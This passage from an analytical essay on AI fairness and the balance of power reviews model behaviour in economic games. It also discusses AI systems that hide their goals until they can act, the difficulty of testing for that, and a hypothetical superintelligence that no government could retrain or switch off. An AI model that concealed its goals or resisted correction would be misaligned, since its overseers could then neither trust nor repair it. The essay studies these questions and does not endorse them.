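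The same adjustment worked in other games. In one where an investor can entrust money to a partner, the model's average investment rose from 16.4 percent to 43.2 percent, or fell to 2.8 percent when Zhang and colleagues reversed the adjustment. In the ultimatum game, the adjustment changed the offers the model made and the lowest offers it would accept. The model's fairness is therefore more than a memorized answer to one famous game, but anyone with access to the model's inner workings can reduce it.

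Models also behave less gently when they bargain. Many refuse low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless told to maximize their own gain, according to research surveyed in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), pairs of models played an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers, and the stronger models consistently did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro won an average of 83.35 as proposer against the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini, a very lopsided division.

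This resembles the experiments in which people treated slightly powerful responders worse than powerless ones. The comparison is loose because different researchers tested different models under different instructions. Still, it suggests that an even split in the dictator game does not reliably predict how a model will treat a weaker party in a negotiation. All these models were also much less capable than the leading ones of late 2026, and none had real power over its partner.

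### Whether training could replace parity

An AI could in principle be fair for reasons unrelated to the balance of power. People probably became fair, to the extent that they are, by living among others who could resist them. An AI need not share that history, because its developers choose what to reward during training. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, developers could aim for a system with a strong dislike of being ahead (a β above 0.5) and no dislike of being behind (an α of zero). Fehr and Schmidt excluded this combination by assuming that β is no larger than α, but their assumption was about people and need not hold for an AI.

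Training would also fit the mixed position, in which fairness begins under parity and persists after parity ends. Developers have power over an AI while they train it and could use that power to instill restraint. Rost also mentions that a very capable AI might accept correction because its own reasoning led it to value human trust, a possibility closer to the convergence view. Nobody knows whether either kind of restraint would survive a large increase in the AI's power.

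Tests can't easily show whether an AI is fair by conviction or waiting for a better opportunity. Developers test an AI while they can still retrain it or shut it down, so either kind of AI could give the same answers. For the same reason, it is hard to learn what a forager does with honey when he is alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. Looking inside a model, as Zhang and colleagues did, may eventually provide better evidence than its answers.

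Even if training made an AI really fair, a company or government could retrain it to favor its owner, much as a different instruction makes Llama selfish. Whether it stayed fair would then depend on the balance of power among people, because someone would have to stop the owner from changing it.

The Forethought essay considers whether weaker countries could prevent such a change by asking the United States to build a superintelligence that would refuse to help the US crush them. The promise would hold only if no American government could retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy its data centers. The essay concedes that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, and that many people would consider it insane. Other countries would also struggle to confirm that the promise was binding, because they would have to predict who would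 win a fight between the AI and everyone who might try to overrule it.

Making an AI's fairness permanent therefore conflicts with keeping the power to remove the AI. The wrong people may be able to corrupt an AI that can be corrected, but preventing all changes would also prevent anyone from repairing a mistake in its training. A compromise would be to require several independent parties to approve any retraining, but this would work only while none of them could overpower the rest.
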